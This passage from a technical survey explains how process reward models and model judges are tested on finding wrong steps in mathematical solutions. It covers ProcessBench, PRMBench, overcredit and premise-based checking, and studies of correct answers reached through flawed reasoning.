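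Evidence Gain meets all three conditions, but a language model supplied most of its labels and humans rated only 100 chains. The "no" for the local-global gap affects how to interpret the detectors' results. Under the study's definitions, a reliable chain should lead to the right answer, while 91% of the gap cases had a wrong one, so a detector could separate the two groups partly by detecting wrong answers.

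Reporting results separately requires more chains than most studies have labelled. In Chu and colleagues' study, only 28 of the 2,114 responses with right answers were not aligned or not closed. If a score detected 14 of those 28, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate would run from about a third to two thirds.

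## ProcessBench: whether scorers find the first wrong step

A scorer that only compares final answers can rank most chains correctly without reading the steps. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) removes this shortcut by giving the scorer a mathematics problem and a solution divided into steps, and asking it to name the first wrong step or reply that there is none. For chain C of the pencil problem (12 − 5 = 7; 7 × 8 = 54), the right reply is the second step, which the scorer could not identify by checking only the final answer.

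Zheng and colleagues ask scorers to find only the first error, because people can disagree about whether a later step that builds on it is correct.

### Building the benchmark

ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions to problems from four public test sets: 400 from GSM8K and 1,000 each from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The last two sets contain olympiad-level problems. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions, so the errors are natural. Half the solutions in each set have the right final answer, but many of these contain a wrong step (51.8% on Omni-MATH). Models divide their text unevenly, so Zheng and colleagues had one of the twelve, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, move the paragraph breaks to make each paragraph one complete step.

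Experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics labelled the first error in each solution, with a reference solution to consult. They counted unjustified assumptions and missing conditions as errors, as well as wrong calculations. Three experts labelled each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined until three labels matched. Zheng and colleagues discarded solutions that still lacked three matching labels after five experts. About 30% of solutions were dropped during labelling.

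Experts also disagreed about the solutions that ProcessBench kept. The first three experts all agreed on only 47.8% of flawed Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 95.9% of sound GSM8K solutions. ProcessBench leaves out many of the solutions that are hardest to judge, and a scorer might do worse on those.

### Why approving everything fails

The benchmark uses two accuracies. E is the share of flawed solutions for which the scorer names the exact first wrong step, and C is the share of sound solutions that it accepts. The final score is their harmonic mean:

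F1 = 2 × E × C / (E + C)

A scorer that approves every solution has a C of 100% and an E of 0%, so its F1 is 0, whereas an ordinary average of the two would be 50%. A scorer that always marks the first step as wrong also has an F1 of 0, because it never accepts a sound solution.

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model for programming, approves almost every solution. On GSM8K it accepted 100% of the sound solutions and located 7.7% of the errors. The average of these figures is 53.9, but the F1 is 14.3. Random guessing would do about as well. A five-step solution has six possible replies (one for each step, plus "no error"), so a random guess is right a sixth of the time on both kinds of solution, which gives an F1 of about 17.

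### The 2024 ranking

Zheng and colleagues compared process reward models with prompted language-model judges. These are the F1 scores of six of them.

| Scorer | Type | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Judge | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Judge | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
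| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Process reward model | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |

The best judges beat every process reward model, perhaps partly because a judge can redo a calculation in writing before it gives a verdict. Most process reward models did much worse on the olympiad problems. When Zheng and colleagues gave Skywork-PRM-7B the best possible cut-off for each test set, its F1 rose by at most about four points, so a badly chosen cut-off does not explain the decline.

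The ranking of the judges is less certain because the scores for open models such as QwQ come from a vote over eight readings of each solution, while GPT-4o's come from a single reading. With a single reading, always choosing the most probable token, QwQ averaged only 49.1, well below GPT-4o.

### Two ways to train a process reward model

Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, the best process reward model in that table, was trained on the human step labels in PRM800K. Math-Shepherd's training labels come from counting how often continuations from a step reach the known answer, which is cheaper than human labeling.

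Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested both methods. They used eight continuations per step and two kinds of label. A soft label is the share of continuations that succeed, and a hard label is "correct" if at least one succeeds. Requiring more successes for a "correct" label gave worse results.

Suppose each continuation succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a "correct" hard label is

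P(labelled correct) = 1 − (1 − p)⁸

For p = 0.1, this is 57%. A sound step in a very hard problem and a false step that the model sometimes corrects could both have that p, and they would then be equally likely to get a "correct" label.

Zhang and colleagues trained scorers on several sets of labels. They tested the scorers on ProcessBench and on choosing one of eight solutions that a model had written for each problem.

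| Source of step labels | Training samples | Right answers, best of 8 | ProcessBench F1 | F1 on GSM8K | F1 on Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 | 62.5 | 7.7 |
| Continuations, new data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 |
| Language-model judge, new data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 |
| Humans (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 |

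The new continuation labels gave the best result for choosing answers and the second worst for finding errors. Human labels gave the best result for finding errors, even though they provided the least data. But all four scorers were slightly worse at choosing answers than a majority vote, which got 66.2% without using the steps.

The human labels were for different problems and solutions, so something other than the labels may explain some of their advantage. The scorers in the second and third rows are easier to compare because they were trained on the same solutions with different labels. The one trained on the judge's labels scored 6.4 points higher overall but 13.1 points lower on GSM8K. Continuation labels seem to work when the model finishing the solutions can easily solve the problems.

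On OlympiadBench, the scorer trained on the new continuation labels accepted only 41.3% of the sound solutions. One would expect this if continuations from good steps often failed on hard problems, since those steps would then be labeled "wrong". The scorer trained on Math-Shepherd's data accepted 93.8% of the sound OlympiadBench solutions but located only 7.4% of the errors.

The two kinds of step score also need different methods for scoring the whole chain. A scorer trained on continuations predicts success, so its score for the last step already takes the whole solution into account. Zhang and colleagues found that choosing answers by this last score worked better than using the product or minimum of all the step scores, but that the product and minimum worked better for scorers trained on human or judge labels.

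Several published process reward models had in effect become answer checkers. Four of them, including Math-Shepherd's, gave their lowest score in more than 40% of solutions to the final step, which usually contains the answer.

### Combining continuations with a judge

Zhang and colleagues then combined continuations with a language-model judge, keeping a solution for training only if both methods agreed on where the error was. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed this filter. A scorer trained on them found errors much better than one trained on all the continuation labels. It did about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels, with fewer than half as many solutions.

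Their final scorers were also trained on filtered solutions. The 7-billion-parameter version reached an F1 of 73.5 on ProcessBench and chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, 1.4 points above the majority vote. The 72-billion-parameter version reached an F1 of 78.3 and chose the right answer 69.3% of the time. An outcome reward model of the same size chose answers almost as well, at 68.9%, but its ProcessBench F1 was only 38.9.

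The ProcessBench results may slightly overstate how well the new scorers perform, because Alibaba's Qwen team made both the scorers and the benchmark, and eight of the twelve models that generated its solutions are Qwen models.

### Does ProcessBench still separate strong scorers?

Trained process reward models still get different scores on ProcessBench. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a new training method beat ordinary step-by-step training by 9.2% on the benchmark, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, the scorer from Zhang and colleagues, had the best overall result in that comparison. A model trained on automatically generated labels had a very low F1.

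Strong judges have little room left to improve on the benchmark, since o1-mini already scored 87.9 out of 100 in 2024. Zheng and colleagues warn that some labels may be wrong, especially on the olympiad problems. *Reasoning Jury* adds that the problems come from public test sets, which newer models may have seen in training, and that small open models wrote many of the solutions.

A high score on ProcessBench also does not carry over to harder mathematics. On the advanced competition problems of *Hard2Verify* (2025), the larger Qwen scorer reached 37.3 at finding the first error, compared with 78.3 on ProcessBench.

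Newer general models still have trouble explaining what is wrong with an advanced proof. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), judges first decide whether a model-written proof is valid. For a stricter score, an automatic checker also compares their reasons and the location of the error with the experts' notes, and both must match.

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for a matching reason |
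|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

In about a quarter of its correct rejections, GPT-5.5 gave an explanation that did not match the experts'. Its harmonic mean under the stricter rule was 64.9, just below DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 65.1, the best result. It would have been 76.0 if only the verdict counted.

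### Which errors scorers miss

ProcessBench does not label types of error. To build *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o insert particular types of error into correct PRM800K solutions, producing 6,216 test cases with 83,456 labelled steps. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and found more than 92% of the changes correct.

The next table gives the average score of fourteen process reward models, the score of the best general model that Song and colleagues tested on the full set, and the score for people. Each score combines F1 on correct steps with F1 on wrong steps, and random guessing gets 50 overall. The examples apply each fault to the pencil problem.

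| Inserted fault | Example | Process reward models | Gemini 2.0 Thinking | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant step | "Half of 12 boxes is 6 boxes" | 50.5 | 68.5 | 80.2 |
| Circular reasoning | "7 remain because 5 are sold, and 5 are sold because 7 remain" | 52.9 | 63.8 | 81.7 |
| Missing condition | "7 boxes remain, so 56 pencils remain" | 54.4 | 60.3 | 81.6 |
| Rule that does not apply here | "7 × 8 = 8, as on a 12-hour clock" | 56.3 | 71.0 | 81.3 |
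| Conflict between steps | "7 boxes remain. The 9 remaining boxes hold 72" | 58.1 | 71.3 | 85.0 |
| Subtle trap | "12 × 8 = 96, and 96 − 5 = 91 remain" | 59.5 | 65.7 | 82.1 |
| False statement | "7 × 8 = 54" | 61.5 | 72.9 | 84.8 |
| Confident false statement | "Clearly, 7 × 8 = 54" | 64.2 | 71.8 | 86.1 |
| None: another valid method | "96 − 40 = 56" | 95.3 | 99.8 | 96.2 |

The solutions in the last row contain no errors, so a scorer that approves every step gets a perfect score there. One small model scored 100 on that row but only 52.6 overall.

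The process reward models do worst on redundancy, where every step is still true. Many were never trained to penalise it. Zheng and colleagues, for example, counted PRM800K's neutral steps as correct when they trained their own scorer. ReasonEval-7B scored highest of the fourteen on redundancy, with 61.0. It comes from *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, which rates redundancy separately from validity.

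Missing conditions are a more serious weakness, because a chain that lacks them does not support its answer. Even Gemini scored more than 20 points below people on these cases. ROSCOE also had trouble with missing steps, so better language understanding has not made this fault easy to detect.

Song and colleagues also compared seven process reward models' PRMBench scores with their success at choosing among eight solutions, and found a Somers' D of −0.05 between the two. Seven models are too few for a precise estimate, and their selection results were nearly equal, between 72.7% and 75.1%. But the result agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding on ProcessBench that success at choosing answers is a poor guide to how well a model finds wrong steps.

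### Overcredit: high scores for plausible wrong steps

Process reward models err mostly by approving wrong steps. On PRMBench, ReasonEval-7B approved 95.5% of the correct steps but caught only 21.2% of the wrong ones. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) call this overcredit and attribute it partly to the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct, but only 14.2% of whole solutions are. A wrong solution can have many correct steps before its first error, so a scorer trained on individual steps learns mostly from correct ones.

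Their remedy, PRISM, trains the scorer on pairs of steps. Each pair has one correct and one wrong continuation of the same unfinished solution, and training lowers this loss:

loss = −log σ(score of the correct step − score of the wrong step), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the correct step scores 0.85 and the wrong one 0.80, the loss is 0.67. If they score 0.40 and 0.45, it rises to 0.72, because the wrong step now scores higher. Ordinary training would push the correct step's score towards 1 and the wrong step's towards 0 separately, even when their order was already right.

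PRM800K supplied about 26,000 such pairs. To get more, Agrawal and colleagues took later steps from the same solution and treated them as wrong at an earlier point. In chain A, "7 × 8 = 56" would be the wrong first step. Such a step is true but comes too early, so the scorer learns to penalise incoherent steps as well as invalid ones. This brought the total to about 220,000 pairs without new human labels. Training starts with easy pairs and moves on to harder ones.

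The next table shows the effect on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen scorer, tested on PRMBench.

| Training | Wrong steps approved | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original scorer | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Ordinary loss with the added data | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| Pairs only, 12,000 | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| PRISM in full | 47.1% | 12.7% |

PRISM reduced false approvals by 22 percentage points and increased false rejections by 8. The average of the accuracies on valid and invalid steps rose from 63% to 70%. The false approval rate of 47.1% is still high, but it probably overstates how many invalid steps the scorer approves, because about a quarter of PRMBench's cases have redundant or circular steps inserted, and a redundant step can be true.

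On ProcessBench, the same training mostly made the scorer stricter. By the last reported stage, the share of MATH errors it located had risen from 67.0% to 72.6%, but the share of sound solutions it accepted had fallen from 91.1% to 82.0%. F1 on MATH barely changed, from 77.2 to 77.0, and F1 on OlympiadBench fell from 66.7 to 64.8. A sound solution fails if the scorer rejects any of its steps, so extra false rejections lower the score more here than in a test that counts steps separately.

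Agrawal and colleagues argue that false approvals are worse than false rejections when a scorer chooses among many solutions. Suppose a share p of solutions is sound, and the scorer approves every sound one along with a share α of the flawed ones. However many solutions it sees, the one it picks is sound with a probability of at most

p / (p + (1 − p)α)

For p = 0.3 and α = 0.5, the limit is 46%. If the scorer makes only false rejections, generating more solutions eventually brings the probability to 1. Real scorers make both kinds of mistake, and then false rejections lower the limit too. If the scorer in the example also rejects 20% of the sound solutions, the limit falls to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.35), or 41%.

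Prompted judges have a similar problem with strictness. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-8B often wrote a superficial justification for its verdict. When it wrongly approved a step, it tended to restate the faulty calculation without redoing it, and when it wrongly rejected one, it treated a matter of style as an error.

Researchers traced a judge model's tendency to approve or reject a step to its internal state at the paragraph break just before it starts writing about that step. Shifting this state in one direction made the judge catch more errors but also reject more sound solutions, and shifting it the other way did the reverse. To avoid this trade-off, they added a small classifier that first predicts whether the solution is sound and then picks the direction. On ProcessBench, this raised the F1 of a 1.7-billion-parameter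 judge 3.7 points above voting over several readings, with a quarter of the computation.

### Checking each step only against its premises

A scorer may also miss an error because most of the text in front of it has nothing to do with the step. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, therefore show the judge only the earlier statements that a step relies on. The method works as follows:

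1. A language model lists the premises of each step, taken from the question and the earlier steps.
2. It checks the step's calculations without any other text.
3. It checks whether the step is consistent with its premises alone.
4. A program follows the links between steps and marks any otherwise correct step that rests on a wrong one.

In the chain "12 × 8 = 86; 5 × 8 = 40; 86 − 40 = 46", the program would mark the subtraction as an inherited error, which *PHANTOM RECALL* calls a cascading error.

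Mukherjee and colleagues tested the method on 607 chains, most of them written by Llama 3.1 8B, and reported that it raised accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 68.5% to 79.8% on GSM8K and from 66.5% to 76.5% on MATH. GPT-4o found 94% of the premises on GSM8K, and giving it the reference premises instead did not improve its accuracy there, so finding the premises was not the main difficulty.

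The gain was largest for inherited errors. This table shows the share of steps that two judges classified correctly in GSM8K chains with wrong answers.

| Type of step | GPT-4o, all earlier text | GPT-4o, premises only | Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier text | Llama 3.1 70B, premises only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.8% | 94.2% | 96.8% | 88.8% |
| Wrong in itself | 48.2% | 55.1% | 60.9% | 75.3% |
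| Inherited error | 13.2% | 44.9% | 12.0% | 57.5% |

Much of this improvement would not show up on ProcessBench, because inherited errors always come after the first wrong step. The gains of 7 and 14 points on steps that are wrong in themselves better indicate how much the method would help there. These gains may not come only from the shorter context, because the ordinary judge had to choose among four labels in a single reply, while the new method asked about calculation and logic separately.

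The reference labels came from o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model. The researchers checked 71 samples by hand and found problems with the error labels in five. Inserted errors were again easier than natural ones. With premises, GPT-4o correctly classified 86.7% of steps in GSM8K chains with inserted errors and 65.2% in chains where the model had made the errors itself.

Small judges can become too strict under this method. On MATH chains with correct answers, Llama 3.1 8B classified 90.6% of the steps correctly when given all the earlier text, but only 51.0% when given just the premises.

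## Correct answers reached through wrong steps

The easiest way to test a reasoning score is to compare it with final answers, because most benchmarks come with an answer key, while step labels require experts. A score does well on this test if it rates chains with right answers above chains with wrong ones. But a good score should sometimes do the reverse, because a chain can reach the right answer through wrong steps.

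Suppose a score rates the four pencil chains by how well their steps support the answer.

| Chain | Score | Does the chain support its answer? | Is the answer right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct working | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| C: one false product | 0.4 | No | No |
| D: no working | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| B: two errors that cancel | 0.1 | No | Yes |

If the labels record whether each chain is sound, Somers' D is 1, because chain A is the only sound one and has the highest score. If the labels record whether each answer is correct, Somers' D is (1 − 2)/3 = −0.33, because chains A, B and D all have correct answers, but only A scores above chain C, while B and D score below it. A program that ignored the steps, calculated 56 itself and compared it with each chain's answer would get 1 with the answer labels but only 0.33 with the soundness labels, because it would give chains A, B and D the same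 score.

The problem is just as large with real chains. Of the 500 Omni-MATH solutions with right answers in ProcessBench, 51.8%, or about 259, contain a wrong step. A perfect step scorer would reject all of them, and someone checking it against the answer key would count those rejections as false alarms. Even if every solution with a wrong answer also contained a wrong step, the scorer would agree with the answer key on only 74% of the 1,000 Omni-MATH solutions.

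### Why hard problems produce more flawed successes

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, split a model's accuracy into two parts. Let α be the probability that the model reasons soundly, and ε the probability that unsound reasoning still ends in the right answer. If sound reasoning always gives the right answer, then

accuracy = α + ε(1 − α)

The second part, ε(1 − α), is the share of problems the model gets right through flawed reasoning. Suppose ε is 0.1, meaning that flawed reasoning still reaches the right answer 10% of the time. On easy problems, where the model reasons soundly 90% of the time, its accuracy is 91% and about 1% of its right answers come from flawed reasoning. On hard problems, where it reasons soundly 10% of the time, its accuracy is 19% and about 47% of its right answers come from flawed reasoning.

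The formula also shows why accuracy is a poor measure for comparing models' reasoning quality. A model with α = 0.6 and ε = 0 is right 60% of the time, and so is one with α = 0.5 and ε = 0.2.

Human labels from *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* roughly fit this pattern. Annotators read solutions that reached the right answer from two versions of Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model. The shares below are calculated from the published counts.

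| Problems | Right answers checked | Flawed | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 316 | 44 | 14% |
| AIME 2024 | 71 | 29 | 41% |
| AMC 2023 (an easier competition than AIME) | 236 | 107 | 45% |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 124 | 53% |

The share of correct answers reached through wrong steps can differ greatly between strong models. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had former olympiad contestants and finalists grade model-written proofs, including proofs for 112 problems with known answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy when the proof also had to be valid, while OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%.

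Every such rate depends on what counts as flawed. The graders in that study accepted limited omissions. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) counts a chain as flawed only if its average step score is below 0.8. Under that rule, a ten-step chain with one completely wrong step scores 0.9 and passes, although ProcessBench would count it as flawed.

### Sampling more solutions does not remove them

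Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, tested whether having a model generate many solutions to a problem and choosing among them eliminates solutions that reach the correct answer through wrong steps. They ran three Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and three Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 to 72 billion on 100 problems from MATH, 90 from AIME and 100 from Omni-MATH.

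The researchers first checked the final answers automatically. People then read the solutions with correct answers and marked a solution as flawed if it skipped an essential step or contained faulty logic, a calculation error or a misunderstanding of a concept. The researchers chose solutions either by taking the one that a reward model scored highest or by holding a vote weighted by those scores. They also tried two search methods in which a process reward model guided each step.

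Accuracy generally rose as the models wrote more solutions, both when only the final answer had to be right and when the solution also had to be sound. But the gap between the two accuracies persisted for every method. For the largest Qwen model, the share of right answers that came from flawed solutions rose with the difficulty of the problems. On AIME, this share was higher for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model than for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-Math model, mainly because the Llama model skipped more steps and made more logical errors. In one case similar to chain D, it described seven steps it would take, carried out none of the calculations and then gave the correct answer, 245.

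Flawed successes have the greatest effect on pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N solutions has the right answer. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem soundly, but unsound reasoning gives the right answer 2% of the time. Among 256 independent solutions, the chance of at least one right answer is

1 − (1 − 0.02)²⁵⁶ = 99.4%

The problem would almost certainly count as solved. Researchers often treat pass@N as the highest accuracy a selector could achieve. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that pass@N was far above the accuracy of the reward model's choices, but that the gap was much smaller after people removed the flawed solutions. Some of the right answers a scorer appears to miss therefore come from chains that a good scorer should reject.

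The human labels required difficult decisions. Annotators could ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer, but by definition no error in a flawed success makes the answer wrong. One solution they marked as flawed estimated ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as 3.318 instead of 3.847. The problem needed only the whole-number part, which is 3 either way, so another annotator could reasonably have passed the solution. The study also left out models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

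### Six kinds of flawed success

*Curing Miracle Steps* classifies solutions with flawed reasoning by how they reach the right answer. The researchers had a version of Qwen3-4B they had trained only on final answers write four solutions to each of 170 competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed a list of faults, and four annotators classified the solutions by hand.

| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
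| Neglected precondition | Divides by x without checking that x is not 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then claims a rule for all n | 21 |
| Miracle step | After confused working, suddenly writes the correct x = 1003 | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes that the largest triangle is equilateral, which happens to be true | 18 |
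| Error that does not affect the outcome | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

Chain D resembles a miracle step. The researchers' instructions put pairs of errors that cancel, as in chain B, in the last category.

These types do not all support the same conclusion about the model. Failing to check that x is not 0 is a lapse in rigour, but the method may otherwise be sound. Cancelling the 6s is an invalid method that would fail on almost any other fraction.

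It is unclear where the answer comes from when a solution contains a miracle step. When the model had to answer without any working, its 64 most likely answers included the correct one for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on which of the four benchmarks was used. The share was 83% for problems with miracle steps and 63% for problems where the model reached the correct answer through other flawed reasoning.

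Blind guessing is unlikely to explain the correct answers, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 64 random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. Most of these problems are also hard for the model, which solved fewer than 20% of the competition problems in one attempt even when it wrote out its working. The researchers conclude that memorisation probably contributed, since the model may have seen many of the problems and answers in training.

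The evidence for memorisation is indirect. A model could also narrow down the candidates by estimating how large the answer should be. For one problem with the answer 809, the candidates included 808, 807 and 810 as well as 506 and 1,350, which could come from partial memory or estimation. The researchers describe the link between miracle steps and memorisation as a correlation, and their hand-labelled set has only 21 miracle steps.

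### Rewarding the working as well as the answer

If training rewards only final answers, a correct solution with a miracle step gets the same reward as a full derivation. The researchers therefore replaced the right-or-wrong reward with a mark for the whole solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each training problem, with points for criteria such as checking preconditions and linking each step to the next. The researchers then trained a small model to mark solutions from 0 to 10 using these schemes. The score is not reference-free, because every problem needs its own scheme.

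When tested on detecting flawed successes, this marker reached an F1 of 0.69, compared with 0.55 for Qwen3-4B prompted with the list of six faults and 0.38 for a process reward model. Of the solutions the marker gave 0 points, 98.2% were flawed, but so were 17.6% of those it gave full marks.

The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B with these marks and another with only final answers. The next table gives the share of AIME 2024 problems for which at least one of 1,024 solutions succeeded.

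| Reward in training | Right answer | Right answer and sound steps |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 57.9% | 26.7% |
| Marking scheme | 83.9% | 62.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro classified solutions as sound or flawed, and with so many attempts, its errors could inflate both figures in the last column. In a comparison with human labels, it accepted 9 of 304 flawed solutions, or 3%. If a model wrote 50 flawed solutions with the right answer to one problem, Gemini would accept at least one 78% of the time at that rate, assuming independent mistakes. It also wrongly rejected 93 of 555 sound solutions, so a count of flawed successes based on its verdicts would usually be too high. It was not noticeably more lenient towards the model trained with marks.

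Training with marks reduced miracle steps by 71%, from 175 to 50. Neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113, and unverified assumptions fell from 213 to 167. These counts exclude solutions that Gemini gave full marks under the scheme, so they miss flaws that the reward cannot detect.

Human labels show a smaller change. By my calculation from the published counts, 38% of the correct answers were reached through wrong steps after training on final answers, compared with 33% after training with marks.

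With about 400 right answers per model, a difference of that size could be due to chance. The number of right answers with sound working showed a clearer gain, rising from 251 to 304 on the same set of problems.

One category, errors that did not affect the outcome, grew from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer solutions with more opportunities for mistakes. In one problem, a three-part transformation moves a point six times, and the task is to find where the point started. The model trained on final answers undid the transformation only twice, but got the right point because applying the transformation twice returns the point to where it was. The model trained with marks proved this and used it to get the answer, but then wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3) in a final check. Both solutions count as flawed, although only the second contains a valid derivation.

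### Process scores as a filter

Ye and colleagues used step scores to decide which solutions a model should learn from, while the reward still depended only on the final answer. Suppose a model writes 16 solutions to a problem, of which 10 have the right answer, and training has room for eight:

1. A process reward model scores every step, and a program averages the scores for each solution.
2. The program ranks the 10 right-answer solutions by this average, with a penalty for those that have only one step or too many.
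3. It keeps the top four, along with four of the six wrong-answer solutions. It picks these at random or takes the ones with the lowest step scores.

To test the filter, the researchers had Claude, Anthropic's model, look for errors in solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Claude found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of the solutions with correct answers. Discarding the half of these with the lowest step scores removed 65.88% of the flawed ones, compared with about 50% if half were discarded at random. The filter is better than chance but far from precise, since about 18% of the remaining solutions would still be flawed and about 44% of the sound ones would have been discarded.

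Claude found flaws in 6% of the filtered model's right answers after training, compared with 8% for a model given ordinary training on final answers. The original model's rate was 26.28%, so most of the apparent improvement occurred without the filter, though this comparison is rough because the problems were different. Ye and colleagues also caution that Claude's verdicts cannot replace careful human judgement.

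The best filtered version of the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.7% accuracy across five benchmarks, compared with 49.9% for ordinary training. Adding the step scores directly to the reward gave 47.3%.

### Rates for newer models

Most of these rates come from small or older models. *Curing Miracle Steps* includes an early test of stronger models on 32 problems for which the small Qwen model's correct answers had all come from flawed reasoning. Human annotators found flawed reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The problems were chosen to elicit such flaws, so the rates should be lower on ordinary problems. The annotators found o4-mini's solutions so brief that its reasoning was sometimes hard to assess.

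*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2026) tested models on 382 competition problems, requiring both a right answer and a complete justification. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest models, met both conditions on 93.4% of the problems. Some of the remaining 6.6% may have been wrong answers, so at most 6.6% of its right answers lacked a complete justification. The same reasoning gives a limit of 13.7% for GPT-5.4. Both limits are rough because they depend on an automatic checker, whose verdicts were right for 93.5% of a sample of 200 solutions.

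Prompts can raise the rate of correct answers reached through wrong steps. When Petrov and colleagues asked for very short proofs, the models skipped important steps or asserted them without proof. The share of problems with complete solutions fell by a median of 10.9 percentage points.

Human graders may not be accurate enough to measure rates this low. In the study by Dekoninck and colleagues, graders agreed on 90.4% of the proofs that two people graded. If their mistakes were independent, each was wrong about 5% of the time. A grader with that error rate would mark about 5% of a model's proofs as flawed even if all of them were valid.

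Model judges raise more false alarms. In *FaithSieve* (2026), GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected 33 of 153 sound olympiad proofs (21.6%) and caught 95.9% of the flawed ones. Giving it formal evidence reduced the false alarm rate to 9.2% without causing it to miss more flawed proofs.

These error rates affect how to read *Reasoning Jury*, where the panel of Wang and colleagues faulted 32.9% of the right-answer chains. The true share can be estimated as

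true share = (share faulted − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If the panel made errors at the same rates as GPT-5.4, about 15% of the chains would really be flawed. With the lower false-alarm rate, the estimate would be 27%. Neither estimate is reliable, because the panel consisted of other models and its error rates on these chains are unknown. The panel also rated the severity of each fault, and found an average of 0.17 fatal faults per right-answer chain, compared with 2.31 per wrong-answer chain. So at most 17% of the right-answer chains had a fault that the panel considered fatal.

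*QEDBENCH* (2026) describes model judges that identified a fatal error in a university-level proof and still gave it generous partial credit. Such a judge could give a high score to a solution that reaches the right answer through wrong steps, even though the judge's comments explain the error.

Outside mathematics, *AGORA* (2026), a test of work with large collections of documents, manually checked all 413 correct runs by GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none that had read the answer from a file or reached it without the intended reasoning. The tasks require models to extract figures and calculate with them in code, which makes a lucky answer less likely. The check also did not look for every kind of wrong step.

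### Separate evidence for answers and chains

Nwadike and colleagues propose that researchers match their claims about reasoning to the evidence they have. They define three levels:

| Level | What the researchers report | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Final answers only | A claim about performance on the task |
| 1 | Final answers and the written chains, unchecked | A description of the chains, such as their length |
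| 2 | Final answers and the results of checking each step | A claim about whether the steps are valid |

Level 2 uses two measures. The step validity rate is the share of valid steps in each chain, averaged over the chains. The verified solution rate is the share of chains in which every step is valid. In the pencil example, 2 of 2 steps are valid in chain A, 1 of 3 in chain B and 1 of 2 in chain C. Chain D has 2 of 2 if the checker accepts its unexplained answer. The results would be:

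- accuracy: 3/4 = 75%
- step validity rate: (1 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1)/4 = 71%
- verified solution rate: 2/4 = 50%

A stricter checker that rejected chain D's second step would lower the last two figures to 58% and 25%.

Even with all three figures, a reader could not tell how many right answers came from flawed steps. If accuracy is 75% and the verified solution rate is 50%, flawed successes could make up anywhere from 25% to 50% of all chains, because a chain with valid steps can still end in a wrong answer. Researchers would also need to report how many chains had both a right answer and valid steps.

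Even valid steps may have played no part in producing the answer, so Nwadike and colleagues recommend also reporting the results of their faithfulness test, which checks whether the steps reflect the model's actual process.

### When only the answer matters

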